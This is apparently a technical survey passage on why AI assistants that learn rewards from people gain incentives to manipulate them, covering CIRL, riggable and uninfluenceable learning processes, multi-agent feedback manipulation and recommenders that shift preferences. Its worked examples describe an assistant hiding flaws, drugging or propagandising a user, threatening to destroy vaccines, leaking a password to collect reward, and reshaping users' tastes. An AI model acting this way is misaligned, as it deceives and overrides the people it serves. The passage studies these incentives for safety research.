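In an example from early forum discussions of CIRL, an assistant builds houses, which the client either approves or has torn down. If it builds openly, 80% of the houses are flawless and she rejects the rest. It can also build manipulatively, hiding any flaws so well that she never notices them. An openly built house that she approves is worth 10, and any house she rejects is worth 0. A manipulatively built house that she approves is worth −100 if she objects to manipulation and 11 if she likes it.

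Suppose the assistant considers these two possibilities equally likely and has three houses to build. Building all three openly is worth 24 on average. The assistant assumes that the client plays optimally, so it expects her to reject a manipulative house if she objects to manipulation and to approve it otherwise. It would therefore learn whether she objects from her response to one manipulative house. The first house is worth 5.5 on average, and the next two are worth 9.5 each because the assistant would know which kind to build. The total is 24.5, so it starts with a manipulative house.

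A real client can't reject a house for flaws she can't see. She approves it, and the assistant, taking her approval as informed consent, concludes that she likes manipulation and builds the other two the same way. If she actually objects to manipulation, the three houses are worth −300 to her, even though the assistant never tried to change her preferences or bias its estimate.

The same assumption can make an assistant unhelpful. Suppose someone can't solve a puzzle without a hint and gives up. An assistant that assumes she could have solved it concludes that she didn't want to. If giving a hint has any downside, the assistant never gives her one.

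One remedy is to learn about the person's errors along with her preferences. A commenter on Armstrong's post reported that Hadfield-Menell was already planning to work on this. However, jessicata doubted that any amount of data would be enough, because people who like apples would behave the same as people who dislike apples but irrationally act as if they liked them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that observing what someone does, in however many environments, cannot separate her preferences from her irrationality. Favouring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem.

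In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong builds on that result by adding a manipulative first action to the game, such as drugging the human or showing her effective propaganda. If the assistant takes this action, she behaves as someone with preferences θ′ would. Otherwise she acts on her real preferences, θ. The assistant can predict this change but still has to interpret it. It could treat her behaviour after the manipulation as irrational, but it can't learn from observation alone which behaviour to discount. Armstrong notes that the problem wouldn't arise if the assistant could already recognise all of its manipulative actions.

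Alternatively, the assistant could treat her as rational throughout. If our reader demands analyses but would demand digests after some propaganda, the assistant could attribute to her a single, fixed preference for "digests after propaganda, analyses otherwise". Formally, it is only learning what she wants, and the expected posterior still equals the prior. But digests give a reward of 10 and analyses a reward of 4, so the assistant shows her the propaganda if the penalty for doing so is less than 6, and in practice it chooses her preferences for her.

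One commenter considered such failings minor, because an AI system can't be expected to know what a person wants if she can't work it out herself. The commenter also suggested that CIRL may be unable to represent manipulation at all, because both players see the whole state of the world and the human's internal state is not part of it. Another reply called the problem fundamental. The propaganda example supports that view, because the reader in it knows what she wants before the assistant interferes.

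Hadfield-Menell studied an assistant that chooses among several options for a person who is still learning which is best. If the person treats their own choices purely as signals to the assistant, the two can learn as fast as possible. But if the assistant interprets those signals differently from how the person meant them, the results can be arbitrarily bad, even when both are rational.

### Other people and their assistants

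Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that serves several people with different preferences, rather than a single principal, and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. This gives each person a reason to mislead the robot, for instance by exaggerating how much she wants something. In one version, the people first show their preferences by choosing options themselves, and the researchers examine how far having to choose a worse option discourages them from misleading the robot. The people themselves cause this distortion, which makes it harder for the robot to model their behaviour correctly.

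A different problem arises when each person has her own assistant. The derivation shows that an assistant can't expect to gain by biasing its own estimate, but the derivation does not apply to another assistant's estimate. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) shows this with a game about vaccines.

Two teams, a manipulator M and a target T, each have one human and one assistant. The humans state which of two vaccine types they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. As with the paperclips and staples, a dose of the first type is worth θ and a dose of the second is worth 1 − θ, but each team has its own θ. M's assistant can commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines, and T's human then does best to give in and provide no truthful feedback.

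An example with invented values shows why M benefits from the threat. Suppose θ is 0.9 for M's human and 0.2 for T's. If T's human answers truthfully, her assistant makes 90 doses of the second type, worth 72 to her team but only 9 to M. If she says nothing useful and her assistant initially considered all values of θ equally likely, its best choice is to make 50 of each, worth 50 to both teams. M therefore gains 41 and T loses 22. T's assistant may be unable to recover the missing information even if it understands exactly what has happened.

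In a longer account with the same title, Ward (2022) adds that manipulation can make people's preferences impossible to infer. If a manipulator can make any person behave in any way, and chooses her behaviour independently of what she wants, then her behaviour contains no information about her preferences. An observer who cannot tell whether she has been manipulated cannot infer her preferences, even if no manipulation took place.

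Ward and colleagues propose giving the assistants a shared-value prior, the assumption that all humans want similar things. In the vaccine game, the assistants assume that the two values of θ differ by less than some small ε. M's assistant can then use what T's human says as evidence about M's human too.

The assumption gives the desired result in this game if ε is at most 1/18. For M's human, 90 doses of the first type are better than 50 of each only if 90θ is greater than 50, so θ must be above 5/9, which is 1/18 more than one half. Suppose M's human prefers the first type and T's human truthfully says that she prefers the second. Their values lie on opposite sides of one half and less than 1/18 apart, so both are within 1/18 of one half. M's assistant can learn that 50 of each is the better choice only by letting T's human answer freely. The assumption also leaves little conflict between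 the teams, since it rules out strong disagreements like the one between 0.9 and 0.2.

Ward and colleagues consider the assumption generally realistic but list several drawbacks. People's values may differ, influencing another person may be worth more than learning from her, and some manipulation is informative, since whether someone gives in to a threat is evidence of what she wants. The prior could even lead an assistant to interrogate the other human for as much information as possible.

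Rohin Shah, commenting on Ward's account, objected that the solution is temporary at best. Once the assistant has learned all it can about its own human's preferences, it gains nothing from observing the other human and again has an incentive to manipulate her. He was also wary of building in a possibly false assumption for such a short-lived benefit. Ward agreed and was not sure he endorsed the prior himself. He suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for example by modelling preferences as changing over time. This would keep observation valuable, but the assistant must not be able to cause those changes, or it would have a reason to influence its own human as well.

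## Learning processes the agent can steer

An ideal assistant gains nothing by biasing its estimate of θ, because the true θ determines its reward. Developers can't build such an assistant directly, since no program can read θ. They can build a program that turns evidence, such as a person's answers, into a reward function, and an agent that maximises the result. The agent's actions affect the evidence, so they can also affect which reward function it maximises. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses when an agent that learns a reward function while maximising it can steer what it learns, and how much it will give up to do so.

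### Rewards that depend on the agent's own history

The agent takes n actions and makes an observation after each. The full record, h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ, is its complete history. A learning process ρ is any rule that takes a complete history and gives each reward function R a probability, P(R | h, ρ). The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

where ξ is the agent's prior over environments, meaning over the ways the world might respond to its actions. The history affects both which reward function applies and how well the agent scores on it. An agent can therefore increase V by doing better on a given reward function, or by producing a history that selects a more generous one.

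This definition even covers an agent that writes its own reward function. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, acknowledges that this is hardly learning in the ordinary sense. It still uses the word because people call "ask your programmer" a learning process, and an agent can steer that process too.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The answer "banker" selects the reward function R_B, and "doctor" selects R_D. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so R_B gives a reward of 10 and R_D gives 1, whichever parent the child asked. There are four possible environments, μ_BB, μ_BD, μ_DB and μ_DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. The learning rule is the same in all four, but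 whether the child can steer it depends on what the child believes about the parents.

### Uninfluenceable, unriggable and riggable processes

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone fixes the probability of each reward function, and the history only provides evidence about the environment. Formally, there has to be a distribution η that gives P(R | η, μ) for every environment μ, such that

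P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

Suppose the child considers μ_BB and μ_DD equally likely and rules out the other two. The parents have already agreed on a career, and asking either parent reveals it. The child can't change the answer by choosing whom to ask, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. An assistance game with a fixed θ is also uninfluenceable.

Being unriggable is a weaker condition. Let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history hₘ, the expected value of this average,

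Σₕ P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent may be able to make itself more or less certain about the reward function, but it can't expect to move the average in any direction. This extends the earlier result that an ideal assistant's expected posterior equals its prior. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already imposed a similar condition on an agent's beliefs about the true utility function, and noted that it doesn't stop the agent from learning.

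Now suppose the child considers all four environments equally likely. Each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the expected reward function is (R_B + R_D)/2 whichever parent the child asks. The process is therefore unriggable, but it is still influenceable. If the mother says "banker", the child settles on R_B whether the environment is μ_BB or μ_BD, so η would have to assign R_B to both with certainty. If the father says "doctor", the child settles on R_D whether the environment is μ_BD or μ_DD, so η would have to assign R_D to both with certainty. No η can assign both R_B and R_D to μ_BD with certainty.

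In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey compared an uninfluenceable process to a treatment that has no effect on any individual, and an unriggable one to a treatment that has no effect on average. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career, but it is equally likely to change the result in either direction.

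A process is riggable if the expected reward function depends on the policy. Suppose the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer and chooses the reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because substituting the formula for η gives an expected probability of R from hₘ of Σ_μ P(μ | hₘ, ξ) · P(R | η, μ), which does not contain π. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" differently, for a process whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does. This is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable.

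A learning process may be riggable even if it looks more careful than one that is not. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI system that is trying to learn whether humans prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it immediately asks a random guard and believes the answer, it may learn the wrong reward function, but the answer depends on facts it can't change. A seemingly more sensible process is to work out which guard is honest, ask that one, and accept the answer only once it is sure. The system has a reason to rig this process if it is nearly sure that the red guard is honest and about to say "cake", but "death" is easier to maximise. It can then avoid becoming sure, or take control of the guard and force a different answer.

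### Unriggable processes can still go wrong

A coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and the rewards are reversed. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function has a probability of 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because it then gets its reward by losing, and it is much easier to lose a game on purpose than to win one.

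The same gap allows an agent to replace a person's decision with a coin toss. If a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to ask for cooking or tidying, it can toss a coin instead of waiting for her to decide. The expected reward function doesn't change, but her wishes no longer affect which reward function the robot learns.

Armstrong and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart if the set of environments is large enough. The counterpart matches the original process in the probability of every observation and in the expected reward function after every history. The follow-up post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. The ghost possesses whichever parent the child asks and gives its own answer. If the ghost is equally likely to favour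 either career, the child hears "banker" and "doctor" with the same probabilities as before, but the answer now depends only on the ghost's opinion, which the child can't change.

The paper's own counterpart keeps the four original environments but gives them mixed reward functions. If both parents would say "banker", the reward function is 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D. If they would disagree, it is 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D. A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know whether the father agrees, and the average of these two reward functions is R_B.

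This equivalence does not remove the bad behaviour, because the two processes have the same expected reward functions and therefore the same optimal policies. For the chess agent, one can imagine a hidden referee who has already decided which colour should win. The agent always plays that colour unless it chooses the swap, in which case it always plays the other. The process is now uninfluenceable, but the agent still chooses the swap and loses on purpose. An uninfluenceable process bases the reward on a fact about the world, but that fact may not be the one its designers intended.

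In practice, the difference between the two conditions matters most when the agent can get extra information. The child's process is unriggable only because μ_BD and μ_DB happen to be equally likely. If the child finds the mother's diary and now thinks there is an 80% chance that she will say "banker", asking her is worth 8.2 on average while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the child can steer the result. The ghost's diary would change the child's expectations of both parents equally, so asking either would still be worth the same. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* concludes that a process is uninfluenceable if it stays unriggable when the agent receives new information.

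### Accepting a certain loss

An agent with a riggable process may choose an action that is worse under every reward function it could be learning. Suppose asking the mother now costs the child 1, whichever career is right:

| | Score under R_B | Score under R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both reward functions. But the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so it compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother.

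A commenter on an earlier post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, adapted this into an example about a person. An agent can give someone heroin or first ask whether she wants it. If it gives her the drug, it sees her ecstasy and concludes that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, she says no, and it concludes that giving heroin would have been worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better by 2 under either conclusion, but the agent gives her the drug because it expects a value of 5 from doing so and only 1 from asking.

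The commenter asked whether the agent could instead use its current estimate of the reward function to choose an action, and update the estimate only after seeing the result. Such an agent would ask in this example. Armstrong replied that the current estimate also depends on the agent's actions. This is true, but an agent's earlier actions can affect its estimate even if it didn't choose them for that purpose. The commenter had already allowed for this by suggesting that such an agent might be safe even with a biased learning process.

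Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is guaranteed to do better on every reward function the process could select. An optimal policy never does this if the process is unriggable (their Proposition 6). A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty (Theorem 7). Relabelling replaces the reward functions but keeps the rule that selects among them, and it must preserve weighted averages.

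Theorem 7 doesn't imply that every agent with a riggable process accepts a guaranteed loss. In the original example, asking the mother carries no penalty, so the child loses nothing by asking her. Adding the penalty of 1 changes the reward functions and produces the loss, even though the rule that selects between them stays the same.

The guarantee for unriggable processes covers losses that are certain, but not losses on average. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* explains why this is reasonable. Suppose an agent has two equally likely reward functions, and doing nothing scores 0 on both. If it instead finds out which is correct and maximises it, it scores, say, 1 on the correct function and −3 on the other. The −3 always falls on the incorrect function, so the agent gets 1 every time and is right to investigate, even though each function's average score is −1, lower than for doing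 nothing.

### Using the answer the agent would have received

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In their example, an agent is told to maximise a reward function in an envelope. If the function is the one someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If it is whatever function is there an hour from now, the agent can write its own. But if it is the function that would have been there in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still put something in the envelope, but this provides no information about what would otherwise have been there.

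To apply this idea, designers choose a default policy π and define

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

For each environment μ, this formula gives the reward functions that the original process would have selected if the agent had followed the default policy. Because the agent's actual policy doesn't appear in the formula, the agent can't influence which reward function is selected and can only try to do well on it.

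Everitt and colleagues apply this to their grid of rocks and diamonds, in which the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks. The default policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how she makes corrections can predict that under that policy she would have changed the function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. They point out that an advantage over inferring θ directly is that the designers don't have to specify how the user would behave under each possible θ. The agent can learn how her behaviour produces a reward function, as long as this process is the same in the real and imagined worlds.

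However, the agent may ignore a correction that the user actually makes if she would not have made it under the default policy. It may also seek more information in ways she dislikes. Everitt and colleagues give the example of forceful interrogation. Any uninfluenceable process carries this risk, because the agent can still gain by learning the reward function sooner, even though it can't choose which one it will learn.

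Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic way to make a riggable process unriggable by adding a compensating term to the reward function after each action. In the example of the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", suppose the default is to ask the mother. If the child asks the father instead, the method adds R_B − R_D to R_D, which gives R_B, so the child ends up with the same reward function either way. In other cases, the method can produce functions such as 1.5R − 0.5R′, which the original process would never have selected.

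### The parents in a gridworld

To see how trained agents would behave, Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a 4-by-3 grid. The father is one square west of the starting point and the mother is two squares east. Money is one square north and a stethoscope is one square south. Collecting the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, collecting the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under R_D, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The episode ends when the agent collects either item or walks into a wall. The first parent the agent visits determines the reward function. If it visits neither, the reward function is half R_B and half R_D.

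The researchers used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will lead to, and ran it 1,000 times for each setup. They compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one whose default policy is to walk straight to the mother. The mother's answer therefore counts as the correct one. The table shows the values of the policies the agents learned:

| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own reward function | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
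|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent still walks to her and then back to the money, which takes five turns. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money in one turn. The standard agent asks because its learning process selects R_B with certainty only if the history contains her answer, even though the agent can already predict it. Going straight to the money would have scored 0.4 more under both reward functions, so asking her is another certain loss.

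When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. If it asked the father and then collected the stethoscope, it would earn 0.7. If it asks nobody, its reward function stays half R_B, and it can expect 4.9 from taking the money. Judged by the answer the mother would have given, the money is worthless and the agent has only lost 0.1 by moving. The counterfactual agent collects the stethoscope in one turn.

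If all four combinations are equally likely, the process is unriggable, and the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It averages 5.2 by its own reward function. But half the time the mother would have disagreed, and by her answer the agent then collects the wrong item and scores −0.3, which lowers its average to 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks farther to ask the mother and gets 5.0. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, and both agents ask the father and get 5.2.

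These values follow by simple arithmetic from the prior and the rewards. The experiment also shows that ordinary Q-learning finds the policies, though it did so slowly when all four combinations were equally likely. The comparison depends on the default policy. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the correct one, and the standard agent's 5.2 in the third case would have been its true score. Under the counterfactual method, the designers choose between the parents when they set the default policy, which prevents the agent from making that choice.

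### What the designers have to settle in advance

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running, because the agent's actions can affect whether and how they do so. A user can still correct the agent without making the process riggable. In an assistance game, her corrections are evidence about a fixed θ, interpreted by a fixed rule. The risk arises when she can also change that rule. Designers who want to rule out rigging have to get the rule right beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise that is almost unriggable but easier to specify and to change at run time.

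Even a small change to what an agent can do may make its learning process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the secret parts of a forum and earns a reward for admitting users who are entitled to enter. It treats users as entitled if they know the password. The learning process stays uninfluenceable if the bot can also ask users for the password. But if it can communicate with them more freely, it has an incentive to tell them the password while nominally asking for it, because it earns a reward when they enter it correctly.

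One commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* thought this mathematical approach was probably a dead end. Suppose a reward function measures how much the agent's teacher smiles, and the learning process is certain to select it whatever the agent does. The process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher so that she smiles more.

The example shows that fixing the reward function isn't enough to protect a person if the function depends partly on her own state. It doesn't contradict any of the theorems, which concern how an agent comes to have a reward function. The commenter suggested adding constraints that treat the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment. The commenter also worried that an agent whose prior wrongly rules out any influence on the reward function would act on false assumptions about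 the world, which might be inefficient or unsafe.

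## Preferences the system can change

An ideal assistant's expected posterior equals its prior because nothing it does can change θ. If θ can change, the assistant also has to predict the person's next preferences, θ′. On average, its prediction is

Σ_θ b(θ) · P(θ′ | θ, a)

where b(θ) is its current estimate and a is its next action. The result now depends on a, so the assistant can choose an action partly for the preferences that will follow from it. It doesn't have to fool itself or anyone else to do this. Its estimate can be accurate at every step, because the person really does come to want something different.

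The incentive to influence a reader's preferences arises when they respond to the assistant's actions, not merely when they change. Suppose a reader prefers digests on weekdays and analyses at weekends, whatever the assistant does. The assistant can only adapt to this pattern, so it has no more reason to influence her than if θ were fixed.

### A model with changing rewards

The dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) that Carroll and colleagues use to define influence has five parts:

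M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

where

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in;
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in, each with its own reward function;
- A is the set of actions open to the system;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after action a;
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that a person in state of mind θ places on action a and its result.

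Carroll and colleagues assume that the system is given the person's reward functions and the rules for how they change. It has nothing to infer, so any incentive to influence her in this model comes from her changing preferences, not from uncertainty about them.

A reward function also covers times when the person's state of mind is different. Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories in the earlier example, doesn't want the system to show them to him, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist.

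Carroll and colleagues define R_θ practically, as what the best available preference-learning method would produce if applied to the person now. Two applications 80 years apart would almost certainly give different results. Shorter intervals are less clear. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one, but her taste in breakfasts may be the same. Carroll and colleagues think such effects generally shouldn't count as changes in the reward function, but they expect learning methods to have trouble separating them from preferences.

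To find a single true reward function behind all these changes, a method would have to correct for every bias in the person's feedback, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed is impossible in general from behaviour alone. Alternatively, the person would have to give her feedback while fully informed, calm and impartial, and nobody is ever all three. Carroll and colleagues therefore expect systems to keep working with reward functions that change, or at least appear to.

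### Whose preferences count

A DR-MDP is **normatively ambiguous** if no single policy is optimal for every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is an example. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his original views. His rewards match Diana's in the trainer example. With his original preferences, he values conspiracy content at −100 and inaction at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he values conspiracy content at 100 and inaction at −100.

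Over three steps, starting from his original views, the two simplest policies compare as follows:

| Preferences used to judge every step | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 30 | −300 |
| The conspiracy theorist's preferences | −300 | 300 |
| Whatever preferences Bob has at that step | 30 | 100 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, and the conspiracy-theorist Bob wants it always to show them, so no policy satisfies both.

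The problem remains even if θ is treated as part of the state of the world. The system would then have one reward function, R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′), that never changes, and the DR-MDP would become an ordinary decision problem. But someone would still have to decide whether to evaluate each step by θ, the preferences at its start, or θ′, the preferences at its end. When the system first shows Bob a conspiracy video, the step is worth −100 by his preferences just before and 100 by his preferences just after. Using the earlier preferences seems natural, but it is a choice, and it produces the last row of the table.

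Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision problem can represent any other choice of which preferences to favour just as well. For any rule that scores a complete history of actions, states and preferences, they construct a decision problem whose state includes the whole history and whose only reward is the score, given at the end. The optimal policies are the same as under the original rule. The construction works whichever preferences the rule favours, so it can't help anyone choose among them.

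### Judging each step by current preferences

The last row of the table shows the **real-time reward**. Over a horizon of H steps, it is

U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Real-time reward scores each step by the preferences the person has at that time. This looks reasonable because the person experiences the step with those preferences, and scoring every step by her initial or final preferences causes other problems. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use real-time reward, because their designers usually equate reward with engagement, and a click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. A chatbot trained to maximise the total of the ratings a user gives during a conversation would have a similar objective.

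For Bob, doing nothing earns the system 10H over H steps. Showing conspiracy videos at every step earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the remaining H − 1, for a total of 100H − 200. The first video therefore earns 110 less than doing nothing, and each later one earns 90 more. As with Diana's trainer, influence earns more in total once there are at least three steps. At ten steps, it earns 800, compared with 100 for doing nothing. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist from the start, the system would earn more by keeping him one, even over a single step.

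Carroll and colleagues picked values that a person might plausibly report if asked to rate each action in each state of mind, so the three-step figure is not an estimate for any real recommender. Smaller gains would require a longer horizon. For example, if the conspiracy theorist valued the videos at only 11, influence would first become worthwhile at 112 steps.

Their Theorem 1 extends this reasoning to a broader class of cases. The person has an original reward function and a changed one. There are finitely many states and actions, and nothing is random. The system can change her only by taking a particular action in a state it can reach, and she can't change back. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless horizon. The theorem's condition is

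r̄(some policy after the change) − r̄(best policy without the change) > ε

for some positive ε. If this holds, then at any sufficiently long horizon, real-time reward creates an influence incentive: every optimal policy changes her preferences.

To prove it, Carroll and colleagues construct a policy that takes the shortest route to the state where influence is possible, changes the person's preferences, and then follows the policy that does well afterwards. Because everything is finite and deterministic, a fixed policy must eventually repeat the same cycle of states, so its long-run average reward exists. The early steps may lose reward, but the loss is finite, and its effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. The constructed policy therefore has a higher long-run average than any policy that leaves her preferences alone. Its lead eventually grows by more than ε per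 step on average, so at some horizon it has made up the early loss, and beyond that horizon no policy without influence can be optimal.

The theorem applies only when influence has a lasting advantage. In another of the paper's examples, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, so influence is optimal only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to Bob, who returns to his original views when the videos stop, though the direct calculation gives the same result. The theorem gives a sufficient condition and doesn't specify how long a "sufficiently long" horizon is.

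### Influence that neither state of mind wants

Bob's two sets of preferences at least disagree, so one of them approves of what the system does. In a further example by Carroll and colleagues, neither does. The person has two states of mind. Doing nothing returns her to the original one, and influence puts or keeps her in the changed one:

| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original state of mind | 5 | 0 |
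| Changed state of mind | 25 | 20 |

In both states of mind, she values inaction 5 more than influence. Always doing nothing is therefore optimal by either reward function, so the example is not normatively ambiguous. But a system that maximizes real-time reward influences her at every step except the last, when it no longer gains anything from her next state of mind. Over five steps, this earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85, while always doing nothing earns 25.

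The whole plan is worth 20 less to her than inaction, whether judged by her original preferences (5 compared with 25) or her changed ones (105 compared with 125).

The incentive comes entirely from the higher numbers in the second row. If we subtract 20 from both, she still prefers inaction by 5 in each state of mind, but the system no longer gains by changing her. We can't tell from pairwise comparisons made in one state of mind whether the 20 should be included, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and adding 20 to both leaves that difference the same.

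A defender of real-time reward could reply that 20 is better than 5, so the system should make her happier. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the question, but they would respect her autonomy, since both of her reward functions favour inaction. They also note that real-time reward relies on the contested assumptions that value adds up over time and that numbers from different states of mind are on the same scale.

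Another possible defence is that Bob gave the wrong number. If becoming a conspiracy theorist would be terrible for him, he should rate the first video lower than −100. To prevent the influence over ten steps, he would have to rate it below −800, and that threshold falls further as the horizon grows. But if the original Bob may adjust his ratings to get the outcome he wants, the conspiracy theorist may raise his for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the two would indefinitely keep making their ratings more extreme to outweigh each other's.

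### Easier to satisfy or easier to predict

A system may gain by making people more predictable. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the DR-MDP paper, made a well-known version of this claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage Murray quotes in *Algorithms That Change Us*. Social media algorithms are typically designed to maximise clicks. Russell argues that the solution for such an algorithm is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.

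A system can gain from changing a user's preferences in two ways. Some preferences may yield more reward than others even when the system knows exactly what they are. Some may also yield more because they are easier to guess, even if all preferences would yield the same reward once the system knew them. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the platform.

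*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) focuses on preferences that are easier to satisfy. A video platform with thousands of clips about football and a dozen about falconry can please a football fan more easily than a falconry fan. In an example that the DR-MDP paper adapts from the cooking game Overcooked, a human and a robot assistant make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate and earns 25 points. The human also enjoys some jobs more than others, and θ is the weight she puts on delivering onions rather than plates. Each soup gives her three extra points if she cares only about onions, but only one if she cares only about plates.

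Doing a job makes her like it more. Every onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and every plate moves it halfway to 0. If she starts by caring only about plates, delivering three onions raises θ from 0 to 0.875. A robot that maximises real-time reward can therefore stand in front of the plates until she gives up and starts carrying onions. This increases its reward even if it can read her preferences perfectly.

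A variant of the digest example isolates the gain from predictability. A reader now values a digest at 10 when she wants digests and an analysis at 10 when she wants analyses, so neither preference is easier to satisfy. Which she wants is a fresh coin toss each morning. The assistant can ask her every day at a cost of 1. It can also pay 1 once, at the start, to make her uniform, so that she wants digests every day. Over five days, its options are:

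| What the assistant does | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses each day | 5 × 5 | 25 |
| Asks each day | 5 × (10 − 1) | 45 |
| Makes her uniform, then serves digests | 5 × 10 − 1 | 49 |

Making her preferences uniform is best because the assistant incurs a penalty once instead of five times. Over a single day, the two strategies tie at 9. If asking carried no penalty, the assistant would do better to ask, for a total of 50 over five days. The possible gain from making her preferences uniform is never larger than the total penalty for finding out what she wants. Over five days, the assistant would stop making them uniform if the penalty for doing so were more than 5.

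In the original example, by contrast, a digest was worth 10 to one kind of reader and an analysis only 4 to the other. Suppose that the preference lasts, the assistant already knows it, and converting a reader of analyses to digests reduces the assistant's reward by 1. Over five days, its total reward is 20 if it serves her analyses and 49 if it converts her first and then serves her digests. Knowing her preference perfectly doesn't remove the incentive to change it, though it would remove the incentive to make her predictable.

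Real-time reward also leaves out what the reader loses. If the assistant had not changed her preferences, she would have wanted analyses on about half of the days. Judged by those preferences, five days of digests are worth 25 on average, or 24 after the deduction for changing her, while asking is still worth 45. The ideal assistant asked questions because it was uncertain about her preferences, but once it can change them, it has an incentive to make the questions unnecessary and avoid the deduction for asking.

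Research on "performative prediction", which studies predictions that change what they predict, describes the same gain for whole populations. *Performative Prediction* (2023) divides the error of a new model m into two parts. Let m₀ be the model now in use, and let D(m) be the data people produce once m is in use. Then

error of m once in use = Risk(m, D(m₀)) + [Risk(m, D(m)) − Risk(m, D(m₀))]

The first term is m's error in predicting people as they are now, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracketed term is the change in that error caused by people responding to m, and reducing it is steering. Suppose 70% of users now choose sport over politics. A model that always predicts sport is wrong 30% of the time. If the platform promotes sport until 90% choose it, the error falls to 10%, although the model has learned nothing new about its users. The bracketed term is then −20 percentage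 points.

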